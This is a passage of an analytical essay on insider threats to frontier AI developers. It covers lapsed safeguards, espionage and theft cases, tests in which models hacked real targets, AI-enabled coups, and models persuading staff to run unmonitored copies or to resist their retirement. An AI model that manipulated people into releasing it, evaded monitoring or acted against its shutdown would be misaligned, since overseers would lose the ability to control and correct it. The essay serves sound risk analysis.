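This was the organisation's omission, because no single act accounts for it. The contractors used the platforms as Anthropic had provided them, so they had no safeguard to bypass, and most of them had no way to know that one was missing. Somebody presumably applied the wrong setting at some point, but the gap lasted eleven months because nobody checked whether the classifiers were running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's previous Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, had not considered the platforms as a possible source of risk. Testing their safeguards was therefore probably nobody's job.

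Reason called weaknesses like this latent, meaning that designers and managers build them into a system long before an accident, and they stay hidden until something else goes wrong. Here, one setting controlled both the blocking and the record of flagged requests. Anthropic's plans of October 2024 describe four separate layers of safeguards, each of which should catch what gets past the others: control over who has access, classifiers that work during the conversation, slower review afterwards, and a process for finding jailbreaks. On the feedback platforms, the layers failed together. The first was weak because many of the vendors screened contractors poorly, the second was off, and the reviewers received no flags to follow up.

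*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly sending a system examples that it ought to block. One such message to the feedback platforms would have exposed the fault within a day. Better training, stricter discipline or a faster official system would not have helped, because nobody was tempted to take a shortcut.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything that people had written on the platforms for harmful biological content. According to The Next Web, the search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same infrastructure. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get a model to misbehave so that the developer can fix it. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations whose content had both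 harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real risk.

The review is reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about a careful attacker. Anthropic says that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Requests for dangerous information would look normal in that role. By subtraction, there were 378 high-risk red-teaming transcripts, and staff read fewer than a tenth of them. If ten of the 378 had come from an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Even a reader who came across one might have mistaken it for good red-teaming.

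Anthropic's other argument is that most of the conversations were short, while real progress towards a weapon would take weeks of repeated help. thezvi is less sure, because a would-be attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, and a single conversation could then make a large difference. Somebody could also have spread a project over months of short conversations, since the 133 million exchanges by some 50,000 contractors come to about 2,660 each. Still, Anthropic is probably right that nothing terrible came of it, because very few people want to build such a weapon, and a contractor who did would have had to know or discover that the filters were off.

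The existence of such a gap may be the more important finding. Anthropic concluded that other, unknown problems of the same kind are more likely than it had thought. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. thezvi writes that if he heard somebody had got around the classifiers, he would now think it quite likely that they had used a route where the classifiers didn't run and hadn't needed a jailbreak.

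### Experiments that nobody approved

Good public examples of unapproved experiments at AI developers are scarce, but owners of other expensive computers have long had trouble with staff who use them for private projects.

In February 2018, Russia's nuclear centre in the closed city of Sarov announced that employees had tried to use its computers for private purposes, including cryptocurrency mining. Mining earns new units of a currency such as bitcoin and takes a great deal of computing power. They had access to one of Russia's most powerful supercomputers, which the centre kept off the internet for security. Russian media reported that an attempt to connect it alerted the security department. A court later convicted three engineers and sentenced one of them to prison.

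Scientists have done similar things with less at stake. The inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported in 2014 that a researcher had used supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. He used more than $150,000 of computing time to produce bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. He claimed he was running tests, but neither university had authorised any.

These people wanted money, so they are poor evidence about the motives of a curious AI researcher. But they show that trusted staff will misuse scarce computers even at a guarded nuclear site where they risk prison. The American case also shows that a weak motive can be enough. The researcher used $150,000 worth of computer time to get $10,000 in bitcoin, which made sense only because he wasn't paying for it. An employee who can use a cluster for free might likewise run an experiment that matters little even to them.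 The claim to have been running tests would also be much more believable at an AI developer, where much of the staff runs tests all day.

Running a model without safeguards might be harder to detect than mining cryptocurrency. Mining earns money slowly, so a miner has to keep a machine busy for a long time, and sending out the results requires a connection that a secure site can watch for. A researcher who wants to see how a model behaves without oversight may need only an hour and no outside connection. The work would also look much like everyone else's, since the cluster is there to run models.

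The possible harm is different too. Mining software repeats the same calculation, so the owner loses computing time and perhaps some security. A model given tools can do things the person did not ask for, using that person's permissions. The danger is greatest if the experiment is about bad behaviour. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a helpful-only model would try to copy itself if it thought nobody was watching. An approved test would run on an isolated machine, but if the researcher runs it secretly on the ordinary cluster, the model could actually copy itself.

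A case involving Anthropic's contractors comes closer to AI experiments. In April 2026, after a tip from an outsider, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and had used the models for things outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that they had access for several weeks, and that for about two of those weeks they could use Mythos Preview without its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody obtained weights or customer data. The contractors clearly acted deliberately, but the accounts do not say why. They may have been curious about a model they could not otherwise use, or they may have wanted its answers to train another model, which would worry thezvi most.

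Researchers who believe their experiment is important present a harder problem. They may think the review board is too slow, or that the company doesn't want to learn how dangerous its model is. Sometimes they will be right. But Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that such judgements are unreliable when any member of a group can act alone, because the most optimistic member then decides. Suppose a proposed experiment is a bad idea, and each of 100 employees with the necessary access has an independent 2% chance of wrongly thinking it worth doing. The chance that at least one of them thinks so is 87%, so the experiment will probably happen even though nearly everyone is against it.

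The true figure would be lower, because colleagues talk to each other and see the same evidence, so their mistakes are not fully independent, and because most people who favour an experiment would not run it without permission. The argument still gives a researcher a reason to distrust their confidence when colleagues with the same information have decided against a run. It also gives the company a reason to explain its refusals, since a researcher who hears only "no" does not learn what the others know.

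### Tests that managers approve despite warnings

Managers can also approve a risky test over their staff's objections. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that managers at OpenAI had approved tests despite employees' warnings about monitoring. An overruled warning does not prove that the managers were wrong, because employees also raise concerns about many tests that end without trouble and rarely make the news. But gaps in monitoring can have serious consequences. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests in which its agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

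More people know about an approved test than a secret one, so more people can object or notice that something is going wrong, and there is usually a record of who decided what. But an approved test can also use far more computing power than one person could take unnoticed, and it can run for weeks. An engineer who starts an approved run is following instructions, and has to defy a manager to stop it. Ideas such as the compliance budget don't help much with approved tests, because nobody is skipping a safeguard that the plan includes.

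Some approved tests also need the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's 2024 plans let the company adjust safeguards for purposes such as safety testing, after checking how trustworthy the partner is and how beneficial the work would be. Anthropic calls this vetting a "compensating control", meaning that it makes up for the removed safeguard. It does so only partly, because vetting lowers the chance that the tester will misuse the model but doesn't affect what the model itself does.

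In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested models' hacking skills with the normal safeguards off and deliberately gave them internet access. According to ai.rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times, and in ten of the runs a model acted on its own against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious one, the model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project that it had mistaken for its target. The testers were authorized to run these tests and meant no harm.

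People who approve a test also rely on what others tell them about it, which can be false. thezvi notes that in one of Anthropic's evaluations the model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. That is about one incident in 47,000, so a team that watched a few hundred runs would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its old tests after the events at OpenAI.

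One of Reason's main examples was a much worse test. In April 1986 the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear plant wanted to find out whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the reactor's cooling pumps for a short time. The test plan required them to disconnect the emergency cooling system. In Reason's account, a competent crew then went beyond the plan to finish the test, running the reactor in a dangerous state and blocking automatic shutdowns that would have ended the test. In 1992 an international advisory group put much more of the blame on the reactor's design than this account does, and concluded that some of the supposed violations had not broken any rule.

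The case still shows how conditions can change after a test is planned. The electricity grid needed power that day, which delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to a night shift that had not prepared for it, but the plan stayed the same. A test of an AI model can similarly go beyond what managers approved if the team later adds a tool, gives the model wider permissions or lets it run for another week.

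## Deliberate misuse by employees, spies and executives

Very few people who work on frontier models want to hurt anybody with one, and no insider at a frontier developer is publicly known to have run a model outside its safeguards to cause serious harm. The known cases involve theft, eavesdropping, sabotage and tampering with a model's instructions. The closest case is probably the contractors' unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has confirmed. Their purpose is unclear. Some of the model's safeguards were off, but the contractors reached it through Anthropic's own systems, so it is doubtful whether this was a rogue deployment.

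### Running the model or stealing it

A malicious insider can run the model on the developer's machines or copy the weights and run them elsewhere. The first option is cheaper because the developer has already paid for the chips. It also gives the insider access to the developer's newest model, perhaps in a helpful-only version that outsiders never get. A model running on the developer's machines can act with the insider's permissions, so it might read internal documents or change the code that trains its successor. Somebody with only a stolen copy would have to break into the developer's systems to do either.

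Theft offers more control over the model and more time to use it. Delaney and colleagues point out that theft removes the model from the developer's control entirely, so the thieves can use it to automate their own AI research. But they need enough chips and people who know how to run it, and their copy goes out of date. If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling about every four months, then a year after a theft the developer's newest model could complete tasks about eight times as long as the stolen model can.

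Transformer suggests that an insider could hijack a well-behaved model and use it to hand its own weights to a foreign government.

### Money

A frontier model's weights would be worth a great deal to a competitor or a government, and a thief needs to steal them only once. However, looking for a buyer is dangerous, because any buyer might inform the police. An insider who runs the model on the company's own computers doesn't need a buyer for the weights. If the model is good at hacking, the insider could use it to break into other companies or find software flaws to sell. That would probably take many sessions, and each would give somebody another chance to notice.

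Frontier developers pay well enough to make employees expensive to bribe, but they have a harder time competing with an employee's hope of founding a company, which seems to have motivated Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), Ding copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. While still at Google, he started an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (2026) adds that, according to prosecutors, he had an intern use his identity card to make him appear to be at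 the office while he was in China.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he passed the secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China. The US government has nevertheless imposed sanctions on his business network, and Ding is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

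The trade secrets in Ding's case concerned hardware and data-centre software rather than weights, and he ran no model, so this was not a rogue deployment. But he was still working at Google some 19 months after he began copying files, which shows how long an insider can remain in place. Somebody who secretly ran a model might not last as long, because running a model uses chips that other people want, while copying documents doesn't.

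### Espionage

A foreign intelligence service can probably make better use of stolen weights than a lone thief, because it can supply chips and engineers. It may still prefer to keep its source inside the company. An employee who stays can report on each new model, and an unmonitored run might let the service use a model that its own country can't build, or plant a flaw in the company's next model. But each unmonitored run risks exposing the source, while stolen weights remain useful after the source has fled.

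Spies in technology companies don't have to be senior. In 2022, a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former member of Twitter's media team, guilty of spying for Saudi officials. According to BusinessLIVE's *US trial begins of former Twitter staffer said to be a spy* (2022), prosecutors alleged that he had received $300,000 and a luxury watch in return for personal details of users who criticised the Saudi government. US authorities accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of similar acts, but he left the country before they could charge him.

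In October 2026, prosecutors cited Alzabarah's departure when they asked a judge to keep Abdulrahman Alfozan in custody. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen who worked as an engineer on OpenAI's product team. Prosecutors allege that he hid a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in a conference room where the company's executives met government officials. The Los Angeles Times article *Here's what we know about the man* reports that OpenAI's security staff found the device on 30 September. Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He faces one charge of illegally intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years.

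Prosecutors have since said in a court filing that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join a Saudi AI project, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. He was due to fly to Riyadh three days after his arrest. In November, prosecutors claimed that his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*.

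These allegations are unproven, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'* (2026) reports that his lawyer, William Pernik, called them "wholly out of character" and stressed that the government had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. The defence has since described Alfozan as an overcurious tinkerer with no worse intentions. Prosecutors suggested in a filing, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026), that he might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both.

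OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Even if every allegation is true, he recorded people and did not run a model outside the company's safeguards, so this was not a rogue deployment.

But the filings show how useful an approved model could be to a spy. Prosecutors say that Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool that staff use, about the company's meetings with Saudi officials. They can describe these questions, so some record of them must have existed. A model running outside the monitored system could search the same documents without leaving a log of the questions.

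The results of such a search depend on how much the employee is allowed to see. According to a Reuters report that NDTV published in November 2026, anybody with access to OpenAI's code could also see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The company kept most of its code in one large repository. Its size and complexity may once have deterred some thieves, but agents can now search that much material. OpenAI replied that it keeps the model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict access controls. If so, a spy with ordinary permissions could learn a lot about how OpenAI builds its models without being able to steal one.

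### Grievance

Employees with a grievance may care more about damaging the company than about gaining anything. They could do great damage by publishing stolen weights, because nobody could recall the copies. Those who stay at the company can sabotage its work instead, and an unmonitored model could help one person tamper with much more code than they could alone.

According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accuses a former intern of sabotaging a model-training project by tampering with its code in June and July 2024. ByteDance says the intern, a doctoral student, did this because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. It dismissed him in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology.

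These are ByteDance's allegations. BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* reports that the company said online rumours of enormous losses contained exaggerations and that the incident had not affected its commercial operations or its large language models. Days after news of the lawsuit broke, a paper with the intern as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He had written it with colleagues from ByteDance and Peking University, according to Yicai's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins global AI paper award*.

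ByteDance accused the intern of interfering with a model's training, not of running a model without safeguards, so even its account does not describe a rogue deployment. The alleged interference is closer to a small version of the sabotage of later models that worries Shlegeris. If the allegation is true, an intern had enough access to disrupt a training project over two months. He was also evidently a very capable researcher, so a company can't assume that only weak researchers will commit sabotage.

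### Ideology

People who act for a cause may want different things from a model. A terrorist who needs help with a biological weapon might get it from a short session with a helpful-only model, and stealing the weights would add a lot of risk for little benefit. A group planning a long campaign of cyberattacks would have more reason to want its own copy, which the developer couldn't switch off. Someone who believes powerful AI should belong to everyone would have to steal and publish the weights, because running the model secretly inside the company wouldn't give the public access to it. An opponent of AI development would probably prefer sabotage to using or stealing a model.

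These people can be harder to deter than thieves. A high salary matters little to someone who expects to save the world, and such a person may be willing to go to prison. They may also have joined the company sincerely and changed their minds years later, after gaining their colleagues' trust.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

The risk that a trusted expert will misuse their access is much older in laboratories that handle dangerous germs than at AI developers. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had sent the letters and acted alone.

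Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where he had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years. Investigators linked the spores to a flask in his care by comparing genetic variants. They also pointed to the unusual amount of time he had spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before each mailing. They believed he had feared for his vaccine programme, which a public scare might rescue. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the case against him. The Justice Department closed the investigation in 2010.

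In 2011 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a review of the FBI's scientific methods. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link between the flask and the letters but did not prove one, and that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. By the FBI's count, more than 100 people had had access to material from the flask, so even a proven link would not have identified him. Some of his colleagues never accepted the case against him, which rested heavily on the other evidence.

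If the FBI was right, Ivins got the bacteria, equipment and knowledge he needed through his job, and he could work late in his own laboratory without an elaborate excuse. He also helped the FBI analyse material from the letters early in its investigation. Researchers who test whether a model can help people make weapons would have some of the same advantages. They may have a helpful-only model and a legitimate reason to ask it how to make weapons, and the company may rely on them to decide which answers are dangerous.

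The anthrax letters involved no AI model and so no rogue deployment. The comparison is also imperfect because Ivins already had rare skills, whereas an employee with access to a helpful-only model might have none of them and hope that the model could make up for it. That employee would still need a source of spores, though, and a model can't provide access to a biodefence laboratory.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

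Some insiders can affect millions of people without starting their own run of a model. A public chatbot follows its developer's standing instructions, called a system prompt, and whoever edits them changes its answers to everyone. Insiders did this to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, at least twice in 2025.

In February, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that an employee made the change without asking anyone for confirmation and that Musk was not involved. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that reviewers missed the change and that the employee had seen negative posts on X and "thought it would help".

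Then, on 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt at 3:15 that morning. Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* reports that xAI said somebody had circumvented its review process, and that the company promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. xAI did not say who had made the change.

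Grok kept running on its usual public system after both changes, so neither was a rogue deployment, and users quickly noticed both problems. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* (2025) argues that the May attempt was almost certain to fail because the answers were so irrelevant, and that later attempts may be subtler. A slight, consistent bias in answers about one politician could go unnoticed for much longer.

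If the explanation for the February change is accurate, the person who made it wanted to help the company and its owner. Leaders can therefore benefit from misuse that they never ordered. As for the May change, Platformer points out that Musk himself often shares claims about violence against white South Africans. That doesn't show that he was involved, and xAI said the change violated its policies. But if a company's owner did order such a change, it isn't obvious who inside the company could call it unauthorised.

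### How a few leaders could seize power

Company leaders may want a model's help to gain power, but they have little reason to steal it. They already control the chips it runs on, and a secret copy elsewhere would be weaker and harder to explain. Theft might appeal only to an executive who expects the board to dismiss him or a government to take over the company.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They point out that people who want to seize power have always needed helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards. If AI can do the helpers' work, their refusal would no longer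 stop a coup.

Suppose a plan needs ten people, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes the plan is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). If AI does the work of eight of them, that chance rises to 64% (0.8²).

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. In the first, a head of state or military leader replaces human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. In the second, people who run an AI project build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it passes its tests and is adopted by a government or military but serves them at critical moments. In the third, a few senior people have exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development, and use it to gain power until they can take control.

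The third route depends most directly on a rogue deployment. A chief executive who asked an ordinary monitored model how to take over a government would leave a record that staff could find, and the model might refuse, so he would want an unmonitored version that doesn't refuse. A secret loyalty might require an unmonitored run only while someone is putting it into the training data, because later copies could act inside approved systems. The first route may not require a rogue deployment, because a leader who can openly demand loyal AI doesn't have to hide it.

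A leader might need only a small part of the company's computing power. If a developer had enough chips to run 100,000 copies of a model that works as well as a skilled professional, a leader who diverted 1% of the chips could run 1,000 copies. Working day and night, those copies would put in 168,000 hours a week, as much as 4,200 people working 40 hours each. In a large company, somebody might easily mistake this computing use for another research project.

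Exclusive access also depends on how far a company's internal models are ahead of everyone else's. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would help competitors. If that happens, a few people could have capabilities that neither the public nor the government has seen, even though nobody intended that outcome.

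### Why executives are the hard case

Most controls on insiders rely on somebody more senior wanting the controls to work. Executives can often exempt a project from the usual rules, reorganise the team that watches it, or dismiss an employee who objects. A second person's approval is a weak safeguard if that person's career depends on the executive asking for it.

Measures against spies can make misuse by executives harder to detect. According to the Reuters report, the OpenAI employees who complained about security worried that too many colleagues could see sensitive work. Limiting access would leave fewer people able to steal that work, but also fewer able to see what the company's leaders do. If a chief executive moved a project to a small, closed team, most employees would be unable to tell whether he was protecting it from foreign governments or hiding it from his own staff.

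A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it gets much of its information from him and the people who report to him. Government oversight of internal use is also weak. Under California's SB 53, developers send reports on internal use to a state office, and Transformer notes that a single science adviser reviews them. Companies can file the reports privately, and even the governor can't compel a company to act on them. Oversight therefore depends heavily on whether employees are willing to speak up and whether the law protects them when they do.

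Executives are probably also more likely than other insiders to believe that their own power is good for everyone. Somebody who has argued for years that his company must build powerful AI before less responsible people do may find it easy to conclude that he should decide how to use it. This is speculation about motives, but a company can't screen its leaders for such a belief the way it screens a new engineer for debts or foreign contacts.

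### Objections to the argument about coups

One objection is that leaders of AI companies depend on their staff far more than the argument allows. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. So employees acting together can defeat even a board. However, they used that power to restore a leader, and they had it because the company could not function without them. Threatening to leave gives researchers less power if the company needs them less.

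Countries are also much harder to take over than companies. A chief executive has no army, and a government can arrest him or cut off the electricity to his data centres. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could quickly take over a country from inside a company. The danger would be greater if armed forces came to rely on the company's models, or if its leaders worked with a head of state who already commanded soldiers. Both would take time and involve other people, so somebody would have a chance to object.

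Competition also weakens the argument. If several companies have similar models, no leader has exclusive access, and each company could help a government defend itself against the others. That protection could disappear if AI greatly accelerated one company's research and left the rest behind. The models that METR tested in 2026 were also weak in strategic judgement and stealth, the abilities a leader planning a coup would want most. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are writing about more capable systems, and nobody knows how soon those will exist.

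Another objection is that if a government takes control of frontier models to keep them from a few executives, it gives exclusive access to a few officials instead, which could be as dangerous. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that heads of state, among others, might stage a coup. They recommend that developers share access to their strongest systems among several institutions and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Sharing access would help protect a developer against its own chief executive, but it would also give more people a chance to misuse or steal the model.

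## When a model persuades a person to launch it

The idea of running a model without safeguards can also come from the model. The accounts a model works under inside the official system may not allow it to start a copy of itself elsewhere. But it exchanges messages with people whose accounts do allow this. If it persuades one of them to start the run, it doesn't have to defeat its safeguards.

A model might argue that the company's safety research is failing and that only an unrestricted copy could finish the work in time. It might appeal to sympathy by claiming to suffer or to fear deletion. It might promise something the person badly wants, such as a treatment for a sick child, or falsely claim that a manager has already approved the run. The most ordinary approach would be to give a plausible technical reason, such as telling an engineer that a job keeps failing because of a fault in the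 official system and suggesting running it somewhere else.

### Convinced helpers and unwitting ones

Somebody who sets a model running elsewhere because they believe it is suffering knows they are breaking a rule. The engineer with the failing job may not know this, because she thinks she is fixing a fault. She may not even realise that her job starts another copy of the model, especially if the model wrote most of the code.

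Unwitting helpers are probably easier to recruit, because they only have to trust a technical claim, and people who work with agents accept many such claims every day. A convinced helper has to change their mind about something important. But an unwitting helper is less useful once the run has started, because they will describe the job honestly if a colleague asks about it and will stop it when somebody points out the problem. A convinced helper might lie to colleagues or restart the run after the company has shut it down.

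A model that isn't scheming might still suggest a way around its restrictions because they keep it from finishing a task. A scheming model could make the same suggestion, so the person can't tell from the suggestion alone whether the model is scheming.

### The AI-box experiments

The best-known test of whether a person can be talked into releasing an AI dates from 2002. Some people interested in AI thought a dangerous system would be harmless if it were sealed in a computer and could only exchange text with a human gatekeeper, who could always refuse to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed and offered to play the AI.

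The two players talked in a private online chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid him $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Neither player could reveal anything about the conversation except the outcome. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after these two games, and he says he had already followed the ones for the AI player. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and has to get the gatekeeper to release the AI voluntarily, so tricking him into typing the words doesn't count. The gatekeeper can resist in any way he likes, including refusing to be convinced, but he has to keep talking.

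In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky reports that both gatekeepers let him out. He then played three more games against people who had offered much higher stakes, in one case $5,000. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped, partly because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Three wins in five games are evidence against the claim that a determined person can always say no, but we can infer very little from them about how often persuasion would work. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was far from random, because all five had chosen to play, and for the early games Yudkowsky wanted opponents who said they could not imagine being persuaded. Such people might be more stubborn than an ordinary employee, or more willing to take an imaginary AI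 seriously.

The secrecy is a bigger problem because, without transcripts, nobody else can judge whether Yudkowsky's arguments would work outside a game. For example, a gatekeeper with $10 at stake might release the AI because he thinks the result will make people take the danger more seriously, which would be a good reason to lose a game but not to release a real AI. Yudkowsky has said only that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way". He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

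Other people have played the game since, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, a gatekeeper describes losing. We can't tell from these accounts how often the AI wins either, because people may be more likely to write about a surprising result.

The rules also differ from conditions at a company. The gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI and can't consult friends, which helps the AI player, whereas an employee can end the conversation or ask a colleague. On the other hand, the ban on trickery excludes unwitting helpers. Yudkowsky suggested a variant much closer to an AI company, in which each member of a committee is able to free the AI alone but is allowed to do so only jointly with the others. The AI can talk to each member in secret,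 and each can report the conversation to the rest.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Twenty years later, Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, did take a model's side. He talked at length with LaMDA, the company's language model, and came to believe that it thought and felt like a human child, as Prater (2022) reports in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*. According to Bloomberg's *Google Suspends Engineer Who Claimed AI Bot Had Become Sentient* (2022), he said he concluded that LaMDA was a person "in his capacity as a priest, not a scientist".

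Lemoine first submitted an argument to Google that LaMDA was sentient, along with transcripts of nine conversations, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?* In one, the chatbot claimed to be a person, discussed its rights and expressed a fear of being turned off. He also published transcripts and spoke to a member of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical treatment of the model.

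Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, reports that Google put Lemoine on paid leave for leaking confidential information and for provocative actions that included trying to hire a lawyer. In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, Lodewick (2022) reports that Lemoine disputed this, saying that LaMDA had asked him to find a lawyer and that he had only made the introduction. Google dismissed him that July.

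Lemoine is not known to have copied LaMDA or started a run of it, so this was not a rogue deployment. But his case shows that an employee may break his company's rules and risk his job for a model, even one far weaker than those of 2026. LaMDA probably had no plan to recruit him. Language models continue conversations plausibly, and when someone asks a model about its fears, a plausible answer is to describe some.

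Google told Lemoine that there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and plenty of evidence against it, and Kahn found that almost all AI researchers thought he was wrong. Lemoine didn't change his mind, but he took his case to his employer, a legislator and the public, which gave Google a chance to respond. Someone with the same conviction and access to a model's weights might run the model first and explain later.

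### Users who campaigned for GPT-4o

Many more people took a model's side in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI made the old model available again. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts during nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many users were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice.

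The campaign kept a lasting following, but its success was temporary. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

Lai and Wu studied users' posts, not their conversations with GPT-4o, so their work can't show whether the model encouraged anyone to protest. Such encouragement may not have been necessary. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model trained to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. But the protesters could only ask OpenAI to keep the model running. The people who could have run it themselves worked at the company, and at least one of them felt no such attachment. Wu quotes a post by a member of OpenAI's technical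 staff that called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) offers more direct evidence of people acting on a model's suggestions. Adele Lopez searched Reddit and other sites for users who believed they had awakened a conscious personality in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Many went on to work for it by posting its manifestos, campaigning for AI rights and spreading prompts meant to bring out similar personalities for other people. Some saved detailed descriptions of their chatbot's personality to recreate it on another company's model, often apparently at the chatbot's suggestion. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that the personality began directing some project in about 30% of cases.

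Recreating a chatbot's personality on another company's model resembles a human-launched rogue deployment in that a person does something for the chatbot that it can't do itself. But the user copies only a description of the personality, and the other model still runs with its own company's safeguards.

Lopez had recorded 115 cases by hand and guessed that there were somewhere between 2,000 and tens of thousands. If there were 10,000 among the 190 million daily ChatGPT users she cites, that would be one in 19,000. At that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would probably have none. Engineers may also be less susceptible than the average user. Lopez found that the strongest predictors were heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism, although she also came across cases among successful developers.

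Some readers of Lopez's post rejected her comparison with parasites. One argued that people who sincerely believe a conscious being needs help are acting out of misguided altruism. Another thought the chatbot only reflects and amplifies what users bring to it. Both may be right in many cases, but an altruistic employee with access to a model's weights could still start a dangerous run, whether the belief that the model needs help came from the model or from the employee.

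### Models against expert persuaders

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how persuasive models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers worked at the University of Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

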